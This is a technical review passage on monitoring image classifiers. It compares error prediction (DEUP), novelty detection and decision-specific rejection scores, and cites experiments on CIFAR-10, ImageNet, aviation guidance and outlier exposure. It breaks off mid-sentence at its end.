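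In DEUP, Lahlou and colleagues use the outcomes to train an error predictor that maps the first process's variance to its squared error, which gives more realistic uncertainty estimates. This corrects the size of the estimates but doesn't necessarily change how they rank inputs. If higher variance always maps to higher predicted error, a monitor that rejects the 10% of inputs with the highest uncertainty will reject the same ones as before. The error predictor would then need more information than the variance to change the ranking.

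### Training the error predictor

With a fixed training set and a separate validation set, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train the main predictor $h$ on the training set.
2. Run $h$ on each validation input $x_i$ and record the loss $e_i = \ell(y_i, h(x_i))$.
3. Fit the error predictor $e(x)$ to the pairs $(x_i, e_i)$ with squared loss. The best prediction under squared loss is the mean, so $e(x)$ estimates the pointwise risk.
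4. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the aleatoric uncertainty to get $u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$, the estimated excess risk.

With enough trips in the bus example, the error predictor would learn the risks of 13 for quiet mornings and 37 for evenings with roadworks. Subtracting the noise variances would leave the excess risks of 9 and 1.

The error predictor must be fitted to losses on data that the main predictor did not train on. If it were fitted to the training errors of Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34, it would put the average error rate about 25 times too low. When data are too scarce for a separate validation set, Lahlou and colleagues split the training set into parts, train the main predictor on all but one, and record its losses on the part left out.

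The aleatoric estimate $a(x)$ is often the hardest to get. If the outcomes have no noise, it is zero. If an experimenter can measure the outcome several times at the same input, the variance of those measurements provides the estimate. Otherwise, Lahlou and colleagues set $a(x)$ to zero, as they do in their image experiments. Then $u(x)$ estimates the whole risk, which is a cautious overestimate of the epistemic part.

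A monitor meant to reject wrong predictions should track the total risk, so it doesn't need the subtraction. The subtraction helps when deciding where to collect more data, because new data can reduce only the excess risk.

### Novelty as evidence about error

In addition to the raw input, Lahlou and colleagues give the error predictor a density estimate, which measures how common such inputs are in the training data, and a variance from a Gaussian process or an ensemble. They also give it a flag for whether the example was in the training set.

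They introduced these inputs for tasks in which a model repeatedly chooses new examples, obtains their labels and retrains. Once an example joins the training set, the model's error on it usually drops, although the example has not changed. An error predictor that receives only the example cannot represent that drop, but density and variance change with the training set.

The same inputs may help under distribution shift. A rule such as "losses are high where density is low" can apply to an image unlike any in the validation set, while a rule about particular pixel patterns probably can't. Novelty therefore contributes to a score that tracks error, with a weight learned from the data. If the model did well on the unusual validation images, the error predictor would learn to give low density little weight, and it might not predict a high error for the brightened cat.

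### How well the predicted errors matched the real ones

Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar images. No CIFAR-10 label is right for a house number, so they first had to define the error. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024) explain in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that pointwise risk requires a meaningful label distribution at every input, and that a pigeon shown to a classifier of cats and dogs has none. Lahlou and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the network a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that the correct response to a house number is "no" for all ten classes.

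To give the error predictor examples of unfamiliar images without using outside data, they trained five copies of the system, each on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from the two classes left out of each copy served as the unfamiliar examples. They then trained the main network on all ten classes.

The experiment compared DEUP with an ensemble of five networks and three single-network methods. MC-Dropout switches off random units in repeated runs and measures how much the outputs vary. DUQ compares an image's features with a centre for each class, and DUE puts a Gaussian process on top of the features. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the loss on the house numbers, for two sizes of network, and the AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

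| Method | Correlation with loss, ResNet-18 | Correlation with loss, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | 0.287 | 0.312 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 0.401 | 0.933 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.399 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | not reported | 0.929 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.933 |

DEUP was no better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers, but it ranked the losses on them more accurately, which the AUROC does not measure. Even so, a correlation of 0.43 or 0.47 leaves much of the ranking unexplained.

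The test also uses a special loss for house numbers, $-\sum_i \log(1 - f_i)$, where $f_i$ is the probability the network gives class $i$. This loss depends only on those probabilities and rises with each of them. A probability of 0.9 for one class adds about 2.3 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 0.1. The correlation therefore measures whether a score is higher for the house numbers that the network confidently classifies as a truck or a frog. It does not show how the score behaves when a shifted image still has a correct label.

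A further test on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 images, covers that case. DEUP's score correlated more strongly with the error than the other methods' scores did for all 16 types of corruption. Its error predictor had trained on missing classes rather than corruptions, so this is some evidence that what it learns from one type of shift carries over to another.

Lahlou and colleagues also varied the error predictor's inputs. With the ResNet-18 and only the image as input, the correlation on house numbers was 0.352. Using DUE's variance directly as the score gave 0.378, and using density directly gave 0.305. An error predictor that received both density and variance reached 0.419, and adding the marker for training examples raised this to 0.426. Adding the image to density and variance instead lowered the correlation to 0.382. The advantage on unfamiliar images thus came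 from combining density and variance.

### When a second model can beat the first

A classifier's predicted probability gives an estimate of its own loss. If it predicts rain with a probability of 0.9 and that probability is right, its expected squared loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines when a separate loss predictor can do better than this estimate.

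Gollakota and colleagues show that a loss predictor can beat the classifier's self-estimate of its loss only by identifying a group of inputs on which the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Suppose that on coastal days with a forecast of 0.9 it rains only 60% of the time. The expected squared loss on those days is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. A loss predictor that learns this value beats the self-estimate of 0.09, but it also reveals a flaw that the forecaster could fix. If the forecast on those days changes to 0.6, the self-estimate becomes 0.24, which is correct, and the loss predictor no longer has an advantage. A classifier without such flaws across a large family of groups is called multicalibrated. In their experiments, loss predictors gained more over the self-estimate when the classifier was further from multicalibration.

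This may help explain why plain softmax confidence is so hard to beat at finding errors on familiar images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to selective prediction and links how far a classifier falls short of ideal abstention to how well it predicts its own errors.

A loss predictor is more likely to do well when it has information that the classifier lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an outside model to read X-rays and also has the patients' histories. Features from a different model, such as DEUP's density and variance estimates, can also help. However, the theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it does not establish what happens under a shift.

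### Shifts missing from the error predictor's training data

The main objection to DEUP is that the error predictor is itself a learned model. It learns from the main predictor's errors on validation data and may be as wrong as the main predictor on inputs unlike those data. If the validation data contain no blurred images, it may mispredict the errors on blurred images. Adding density as an input does not remove the problem, because the error predictor can learn that low density means high error only if its training data include errors at low density.

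One reply is to create shifts during training, as Lahlou and colleagues did by leaving out classes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) does something similar for a Bayesian method by drawing unusual subsets of the training data. With enough subsets, at least one should resemble the real shift, but the developer can't know which. Resampling also changes only how often existing examples appear, so it can't imitate a new sensor whose images are unlike any in the training data.

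Another reply is to measure the error predictor's own uncertainty. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, train an ensemble of tree-based models to predict whether a classifier will be wrong. Their risk score rises when the ensemble is uncertain, which they expect far from the training data. But this again relies on disagreement between the ensemble's members, which doesn't reveal bias they share and can stay low far from the data. They also fit the ensemble to the classifier's errors on the classifier's training set, where errors can be much rarer than on new data.

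DEUP has done poorly in recent tests. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) generated outcomes for the inputs of 13 real datasets so that they could calculate the true uncertainty. Of the 17 methods they tested, DEUP was one of the two whose epistemic estimates were worst at ranking inputs. When they trained the methods on white wines and used the estimates to pick out red wines, DEUP reached an AUROC of 0.590, compared with 0.968 for a deep ensemble and 0.982 for plain Mahalanobis distance.

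Their version of DEUP received only the raw input, without density or variance, so the wine result mostly confirms that those inputs are needed. The absence of a shift cannot fully explain the poor ranking on the 13 datasets, because the methods ranked almost the same whether or not the training data covered the whole input range. Noise probably contributed. If the outcome has Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the squared noise has a mean of $\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of about $1.4\sigma^2$, which can easily hide a small excess risk. The error predictor had only a fifth of each training set, about 67 to 954 examples, to average this out.

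Wizgall and colleagues also object to excess risk as a definition. Where data are sparse, a prediction may match the truth by luck, and its excess risk is then zero although the learner had no way of knowing. They instead average the excess risk over all the functions $F$ that remain plausible given the data. If these functions have mean $m(x)$ and variance $v(x)$ at an input, then under squared loss

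$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[(h(x) - F(x))^2\big] = v(x) + \big(h(x) - m(x)\big)^2.$$

The variance $v(x)$ stays high where data are sparse, even if a prediction there happens to be correct, and the squared gap captures bias in the deployed predictor. But calculating these terms requires knowing which functions were plausible to begin with. Wizgall and colleagues know this because they generated the outcomes. With real data, it would be another modelling assumption that could be wrong.

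*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) adapts DEUP to a model that ranks stocks, where the predicted errors helped to identify the stocks the model would misplace. A later paper, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), examines whether the predicted errors, taken together, can reveal that the whole model has stopped working. It identifies concept shift as a change that no error predictor of this kind can detect. Under concept shift, the inputs look the same as before but the correct answers change, as when investors start to reward different companies.

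Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the input distributions before and after a change. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A detector's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracies before and after the change. Sanderink proves that a detector that receives only the predicted errors has a balanced accuracy of at most $(1+\delta)/2$. If the input distribution does not change, this bound is one half, which is chance level. On CIFAR-10, combining the predicted errors of 10,000 images detected corruption with an AUROC of 0.955, but the AUROC was exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed, because the same images always get the same scores.

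The limit applies equally to novelty scores, which also depend only on inputs, so it is no reason to prefer them. For shifts that do change the inputs, Sanderink proves that averaged predictions can track the model's risk, but the proof assumes that the error predictor stays accurate on average under the new conditions, up to a constant. The main objection is that this assumption may not hold, so the error predictors of 2025 and 2026 do not answer it.

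Sanderink's remedy is to monitor actual outcomes as they arrive. In a simulation on up to 100 US stocks, combined error predictions separated bad trading days from good ones with an AUROC of about 0.55, while an index based mainly on the model's recent results reached 0.72. However, the results arrive late because each 20-day forecast can be scored only after the 20 days have passed.

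## The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs even when accuracy holds

Sanderink's remedy works only where the true outcomes become known, but in a factory or a hospital, nobody may ever check most of the images a model classifies. If a camera starts to produce washed-out pictures, an operator without true labels for them cannot tell whether the model's accuracy has held, but can see that the pictures have changed. The case for treating novelty as a target in its own right starts from the fact that a monitor can detect a change in the inputs as it happens, without labels or a theory of where the model goes wrong.

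### What a test result guarantees

The ResNet-34's accuracy of 93.7% comes from 10,000 test images. If future images come from the same distribution, its long-run accuracy is very likely within half a percentage point of that figure. For any other distribution, the test supports much less. Let $\delta$ again be the total variation distance, here between the test inputs and the new ones, and suppose that the correct labels stay valid. The error rate can then rise by at most $\delta$:

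$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{test}} + \delta.$$

The two distributions share a fraction $1-\delta$ of their probability, and the model's test results still apply to that part. On the rest, the model may have been right every time in the test but wrong every time now. With $\delta = 0.1$, accuracy could fall to 83.7%. Heavily brightened photographs hardly overlap with ordinary ones, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the original test guarantees nothing about accuracy on them. The original result is equally compatible with the network's 80.4% accuracy at factor 2 and its 37.9% at factor 4. Guérin and colleagues could distinguish these cases only by running a new test with labels.

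On this view, novelty measures how far the old evidence still applies. The bound is a worst case, and it treats harmless and harmful changes of the same size alike. It gives an operator a reason to stop relying on the test result, which is weaker than a reason to think the prediction is wrong.

### Monitoring a declared operating domain

Safety engineers have a formal version of this argument, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out for machine learning in a March 2024 concept paper. A developer first declares an operational domain, the conditions under which the whole system is meant to work. The developer then refines it into an operational design domain for the machine-learning component. This second domain guides how the developer chooses training data and later monitors inputs in use.

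EASA asks for separate monitors to check whether the inputs lie within the design domain, whether the outputs lie within the specified performance limits, and whether the model's confidence is high enough. The input monitor has to check both the range of each parameter and the distribution. Suppose a developer has tested a landing system in daytime fog and on clear nights, but never in fog at night. On a foggy night, visibility and light level can each be within range even though their combination is untested.

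An input monitor of this kind has to react even when the model would have given the right answer, because the developer guarantees performance only inside the domain. The monitor would pass the 630 ordinary photographs that the ResNet-34 misclassified, which supports part of Guérin and colleagues' argument. Monitors of outputs and confidence are needed to catch those errors. Aviation guidance therefore supports novelty as one warning among several. The warning also has a use besides rejecting inputs, since EASA wants developers to record the monitors' results and suggests using operational data to check whether the inputs have drifted from the original assumptions.

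Engineers define a declared domain by named conditions, whereas a novelty score is derived from the training data. An image can therefore satisfy every declared condition and still show an object that is absent from the training set. Developers are supposed to close such gaps beforehand, but Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, point out that existing methods struggle to prove complete coverage when a domain has many parameters. Ten conditions with ten levels each already produce ten billion combinations. A learned novelty score could in principle catch some of the gaps that developers missed.

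The concept paper is a first set of objectives and is not binding, but EASA has kept the idea. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) still defines assurance as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

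Softmax confidence is hard to beat at finding errors on familiar images, but it can fail to flag unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues give several examples. In one, they trained a LeNet-5, a small image classifier, to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

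Larger networks have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet and three collections of images from new classes, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, softmax confidence also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, it accepted 45% to 56%, depending on the collection. A monitor that tracks the model's errors would also need to flag these new classes, so the result counts against using confidence to detect either unfamiliar inputs or errors.

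Their language example is less clear. It uses BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same 95% threshold, a test based on the model's confidence accepted about 96% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, which is no better than chance at detecting the change of source. But the caption pairs have the same three possible labels, so many of the model's answers may have been right. The result clearly shows a failure to detect novelty, but without the model's accuracy on those pairs it is little evidence of a failure to detect error.

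### Why features and confidence answer a different question

Li and colleagues trace these failures to a mismatch between what a classifier learns and what OOD detection requires. Scores based on confidence measure how uncertain the model is about which ID label to assign. Scores based on features, such as Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution, so both can flag ID inputs and miss OOD ones.

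One problem with feature-based scores is that the network may never have learned what distinguishes a new input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Telling these classes apart does not require features that separate cats from dogs. When they showed the network dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, although a person can easily tell that a dog belongs to none of them.

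Li and colleagues built what they call an oracle to find out how much of this error any feature-based score could avoid. They trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers, to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This gives the oracle a large advantage over a real detector, which never trains on the unfamiliar images it will face. The oracle still could not cleanly separate ImageNet images from the hardest set, ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from related but new classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. However, no practical score comes close even to the linear oracle.

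The second problem arises when the network has learned the difference but the score also includes many irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1 on familiar data, and a new class differs from a familiar one by three standard deviations in just one of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100 for familiar inputs and 109 for new ones, but its standard deviation among familiar inputs is about 14, so the AUROC is only about 0.67. If the score used only the relevant feature, the averages would be 1 and 10 and the AUROC would be about 0.97.

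Li and colleagues measured this effect with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best detection. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions again required the unfamiliar images, and the choice did not transfer to other kinds of images. With the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the score considerably worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. So a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like cannot know which directions to keep.

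Confidence also fails in the opposite direction, by flagging familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the dataset's classes, so a network is reasonably unsure which one to name. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty on these photographs was well above the average for familiar images. Confidence-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

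### Attempts to repair the mismatch

Combining features with confidence helped on textures but gave no consistent gain elsewhere. Larger networks and more varied training data helped, but slowly. The largest network still had more than 5% error from features the oracle could not separate. Ensembles do not solve the problem either, because their disagreement fades as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist.

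A more direct fix is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A generative model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though generative models seem suited to the task because they learn the distribution of the familiar data. Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a generative model of the features with one Gaussian per class. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with a spherical one, the model fitted ImageNet less and less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. They explain that a density describes only how common an input is among familiar data,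 not how common it would be among unfamiliar inputs.

A more basic difficulty is that novelty depends on human choices more than the argument from missing labels suggests. Their example is a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall and a model learns the frequency of each breed, it will treat a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. That is useless for someone who wants to detect other animals. Every new input differs from the training data in some way, so the user has to decide which differences a detector should ignore.

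### What Li and colleagues recommend

Li and colleagues defend novelty detection as a distinct question, but they don't think a system should reject every novel input. They want developers to decide first whether they need a model that copes with a shift or a monitor that detects it. For covariate shifts such as noisy images or scans from another hospital, they think many users would prefer a model that copes. They add that engineers design networks to give the same prediction despite such changes, so the prediction is a strange place to look for evidence of them.

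When detection is the aim, they advise developers to treat new classes and covariate shifts as separate problems. They recommend pre-training on many classes if the detector must rely on a classifier, and adding an "anything else" class only if its examples represent the inputs the system will encounter. In the longer term, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Their work identifies problems with current scores and proposes further research, but it doesn't give engineers a dependable novelty detector.

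### Five kinds of shift

Most of this evidence concerns new classes. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested detectors more broadly in *Expecting The Unexpected*. They used ImageNet as the familiar data and twelve unfamiliar datasets of five kinds: new classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, strong corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs that each contain at least two ImageNet classes.

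In some of these cases, a warning is useful even if the model is right. Under one type of attack, designed against a different network, the ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 74.2% on clean images. A monitor that followed the model's errors perfectly would accept most of the attacked images, but a security team would want to know about the failed attempts. An operator may also need to recognise generated images, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. The photographs with two classes illustrate a different risk. A system that looks for dangerous objects could label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat" and so treat it as safe.

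The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of shift from ordinary ImageNet images, using a vision transformer.

| Score | New classes | Attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Two classes in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
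| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors reliably find only the kinds of unfamiliar input their designers anticipated. Several scores that detected new classes nearly perfectly did little better than chance on attacks. Averaging Mahalanobis distance over all layers helped with attacks and corruptions, but it gave photographs with two familiar objects lower novelty scores than it gave ordinary photographs. However, most scores detected strong corruptions fairly well.

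The combined score in the last row comes from a generative model of the individual scores, which can detect an unusual combination of values even when each value is normal. With the transformer, the best single score averaged 0.776 over the five kinds, and the combined score averaged 0.844. With the ResNet-50, the gain was smaller, from 0.719 to 0.739. The full version can require almost 14 times as much computation as running the network, but a lighter version that added at most about a quarter to the network's computation did nearly as well.

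For corruptions and attacks, Guille-Escuret and colleagues also ranked the scores by how well they detected errors, and found nearly the same order. They suggest that developers may not have to choose between detecting shift and detecting error. However, their error test compared misclassified shifted images with correctly classified ordinary ones. It left out shifted images that the network got right, which only a shift detector should flag, and ordinary images that it got wrong, which only an error detector should flag. Guérin and colleagues included both groups and found that the choice of target affected which monitors performed best.

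### The cost of rejecting good answers

The main objection to novelty as a target is that a perfect novelty detector would reject many correct predictions, 8,040 of them at brightness factor 2. Without labels, the operator can't see that these predictions were correct, but the detector would still reject them.

A warning can prompt the operator to check the model rather than reject its answers. If the operator labels 100 of the flagged photographs, the measured accuracy will usually be within 8 percentage points of the true accuracy, which is enough to distinguish a network that still gets 80% right from one that has dropped to 38%. The operator can then decide whether to keep using the model under the new conditions. This works for a lasting change, such as a new camera, but it helps little with a single strange input that needs an answer now, because there is no batch to sample from and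 the operator must either use the model's answer or withhold it.

A further cost arises when developers train the classifier itself to detect novelty. A common method, outlier exposure, adds a collection of unfamiliar images to the training and penalises the network for being confident about them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), \text{uniform})\big].$$

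Here $\ell$ is the log loss, "uniform" gives every class the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, studied the same conflict with slight random noise as the covariate shift. Without outlier training, their CIFAR-10 network scored 96.1% on clean images and 87.4% on noisy ones. A softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 42.0% of images from new classes. With the penalty, that share fell to 6.6% and accuracy on clean images barely changed, at 96.0%, but accuracy on noisy images fell to 72.6%. A developer who tested only clean images and new classes would have seen a large improvement and missed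 the drop in accuracy on noisy images.

The reason is that the penalty spreads to images it was not meant for. If noisy photographs of cats look to the network somewhat like the outliers, training it to be unsure about the outliers will also make it unsure about the cats. Zhang and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the average log loss under covariate shift:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{shifted}} \ge C - \sqrt{2}\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} - \log K\big)^{1/2} - 2d.$$

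The penalty on images from new classes, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$, reaches its minimum of $\log K$ when the network gives all $K$ classes equal probability. As training pushes the penalty towards that minimum, the middle term shrinks and the bound rises. The quantity $d$ measures how differently the available networks can behave on the two kinds of shift. If $d$ is large, the bound is vacuous, so the conflict is not inevitable. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited in practice because new classes are so varied that some will resemble familiar ones.

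Their own method avoids most of the loss by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, described by one positive number per class. With two classes, the numbers 90 and 10 give the same average probabilities as 9 and 1 (90% and 10%), but the smaller numbers describe a wider spread. Training widens the spread on outliers while keeping the averages unchanged, so the network can flag novel inputs without making its predictions less decisive. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 5.9% of images from new classes and scored 88.0% on noisy images, slightly above the original network.

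The size of the conflict also depends on the data. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the ordinary penalty lowered accuracy on noisy images only from 74.8% to 74.7%, but it did little for detection, reducing the share of new-class images accepted from 58.2% to 53.6%. Scores computed after training avoid the conflict because they leave the classifier unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the best of the four such scores that Zhang and colleagues tested still accepted about 32% of images from new classes.

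## The case that the right score depends on the decision

Outlier exposure helped Zhang and colleagues' network detect new classes but reduced its accuracy on noisy images, so whether it improved the network depends on what the network is for. Paplhám and colleagues argue that a warning score, too, can be judged only after naming the decision it is meant to support. They work out the best possible score for each of four tasks on which researchers test uncertainty estimates, and the four scores measure different things.

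### The best score for each task

Let $R(x) = A(x) + E(x)$ be the model's pointwise risk, where $A(x)$ is the aleatoric uncertainty and $E(x)$ the excess risk. Let $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ be the probability densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a novelty detector may flag at most 5% of familiar inputs. Flagging the inputs near $x$ uses up this allowance in proportion to $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ and catches unfamiliar inputs in proportion to $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. The detector catches the most by starting where it gets the most catches per false alarm, so the best score is the density ratio

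$$g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}.$$

This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, and it holds for any allowance. The ratio contains no labels or predictions, so the best novelty detector is the same for every classifier, but it depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. The likelihood, which uses $p_{\text{id}}$ alone, gives the best ranking only if the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space.

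In selective prediction, answering an input $x$ gives an expected loss of $R(x)$. If rejecting an input gives a fixed loss $\varepsilon$, the model should reject whenever $R(x) > \varepsilon$. If the user instead fixes the coverage, the fraction of inputs answered, the model should answer the inputs with the lowest $R(x)$, since swapping any of them for one with a higher $R(x)$ would raise the average loss.

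*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) instead penalizes an answer only by how much worse the model does than the best possible predictor, which is $E(x)$ for input $x$. It penalizes a rejection by a fixed $\delta$, so the model should reject when $E(x) > \delta$. Paplhám and colleagues call this the regret task.

The rule ignores unavoidable errors, which makes sense when somebody else takes over the rejected inputs. Adding $A(x)$ to both sides gives $R(x) > A(x) + \delta$, which compares the model's risk with an ideal expert's risk plus a charge of $\delta$. In the bus example, quiet mornings had a risk of 13, of which 9 was excess, and evenings with roadworks had a risk of 37, of which 1 was excess. If every rejection carries a fixed loss of 20, the model should reject only the evenings. If an ideal dispatcher takes over for a charge of 5, handing over a morning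 lowers the expected loss from 13 to 9, while handing over an evening raises it from 37 to 41. A real dispatcher also makes avoidable mistakes, so the best score would then depend on the dispatcher's risk as well.

A model cannot compute its excess risk, because that requires the true distribution of outcomes. But a Bayesian learner can average the excess risk over the functions still plausible given its data, which yields an epistemic score. Franc and Paplham prove that a threshold on this score is the best rule available to the learner. Under log loss the score is the mutual information, so their proof gives that familiar score a specific use. They tested the rule on noisy cubic curves, with a learner that knew the noise level and the right family of curves. Across 3,000 runs, the epistemic score gave the lowest excess risk at every size of training set. Total uncertainty did almost as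 well when data were scarce, because most of it was then epistemic. With more data, it did only about as well as a score based on noise alone.

The remaining task is active learning, in which the learner chooses the unlabelled examples that an annotator should label next. The best single choice is the one with the largest expected error reduction:

$$\text{EER}(x) = \bar R - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\bar R_{\,+(x,y)}\big].$$

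Here $\bar R$ is the model's average risk over all inputs, and $\bar R_{+(x,y)}$ is the average risk after retraining with $x$ and its label $y$. Retraining cannot change the aleatoric part, so the whole reduction comes from excess risk. But the excess risk at $x$ is the wrong score because it ignores how common such inputs are. If one kind of input has an excess risk of 9 and makes up one input in 10,000, removing all of that risk lowers the average by 0.0009. Removing an excess risk of 0.1 from a kind that makes up a tenth of all inputs lowers the average by 0.01. Expected error reduction is rarely practical to compute exactly, because it requires retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label.

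### A single formula for risk and excess risk

Some users care about both kinds of cost. They might want to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss on the answered inputs below a limit $r$ and the average excess risk below a limit $\gamma$. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best selector accepts an input when

$$(1-w)\,A(x) + w\,E(x) \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac12 \le w \le 1.$$

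The proof treats each limit as a price. Accepting an input gains one unit of coverage. It also uses up the limit on risk by $R(x) - r$, at a price $a \ge 0$, and the limit on excess risk by $E(x) - \gamma$, at a price $b \ge 0$. The selector should accept when the gain exceeds the cost:

$$a\,(R(x) - r) + b\,(E(x) - \gamma) < 1.$$

Substituting $A(x) + E(x)$ for $R(x)$ and collecting terms gives

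$$a\,A(x) + (a+b)\,E(x) < 1 + ar + b\gamma.$$

Dividing by $2a+b$ gives excess risk the weight $w = (a+b)/(2a+b)$ and aleatoric uncertainty the weight $1-w$. Since $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative, $w$ lies between one half and one. Aleatoric uncertainty never gets the larger weight because it counts towards only one limit, while excess risk counts towards both.

If only the limit on risk matters, $b$ is zero and $w$ is one half. The score is then half the total risk, so it ranks inputs in the same order. If only the limit on excess risk matters, $w$ is one. The same family of rules is best for a user who fixes the coverage and minimises either kind of risk. The theorem assumes that $A(x)$ and $E(x)$ are known exactly and that ties are rare. Ties are common when the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, because the excess risk is then zero wherever the model picks the most probable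 class. The best selector may then have to accept a random share of the tied inputs.

An invented example shows how far the tasks can disagree. Suppose a model must reject one of these three images:

| Image | Aleatoric | Excess risk | Total risk | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| Clear photograph from a new camera | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Rare breed | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 5 |

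Selective prediction rejects the blurred animal, which has the highest total risk. Novelty detection rejects the photograph from the new camera, although the model handles it well. The regret task rejects the rare breed, where a better model would have made far fewer mistakes. The table is not enough to decide which image to label, because that depends on how common similar images are and how the label would change the model.

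The combined score is $0.40 - 0.38w$ for the blurred animal and $0.05 + 0.25w$ for the rare breed. The two are equal at $w = 0.35/0.63 = 5/9$. Below that value the selector rejects the blurred animal, and above it the rare breed. The switch comes when $b$ is a quarter of $a$, so a modest extra penalty for avoidable errors is enough to change which image is rejected. The photograph from the new camera never scores above 0.03. The formula does not include novelty, so for these tasks novelty could matter only as evidence about $A(x)$ and $E(x)$ when they are unknown.

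### When unfamiliar inputs carry their own cost

Novelty enters the best score when the user also pays for answering unfamiliar inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, require the model to answer at least a share $t$ of familiar inputs. They then minimise a weighted sum of the average loss on the familiar inputs it answers, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the share of unfamiliar inputs it answers, with weight $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ below 1, the best score is

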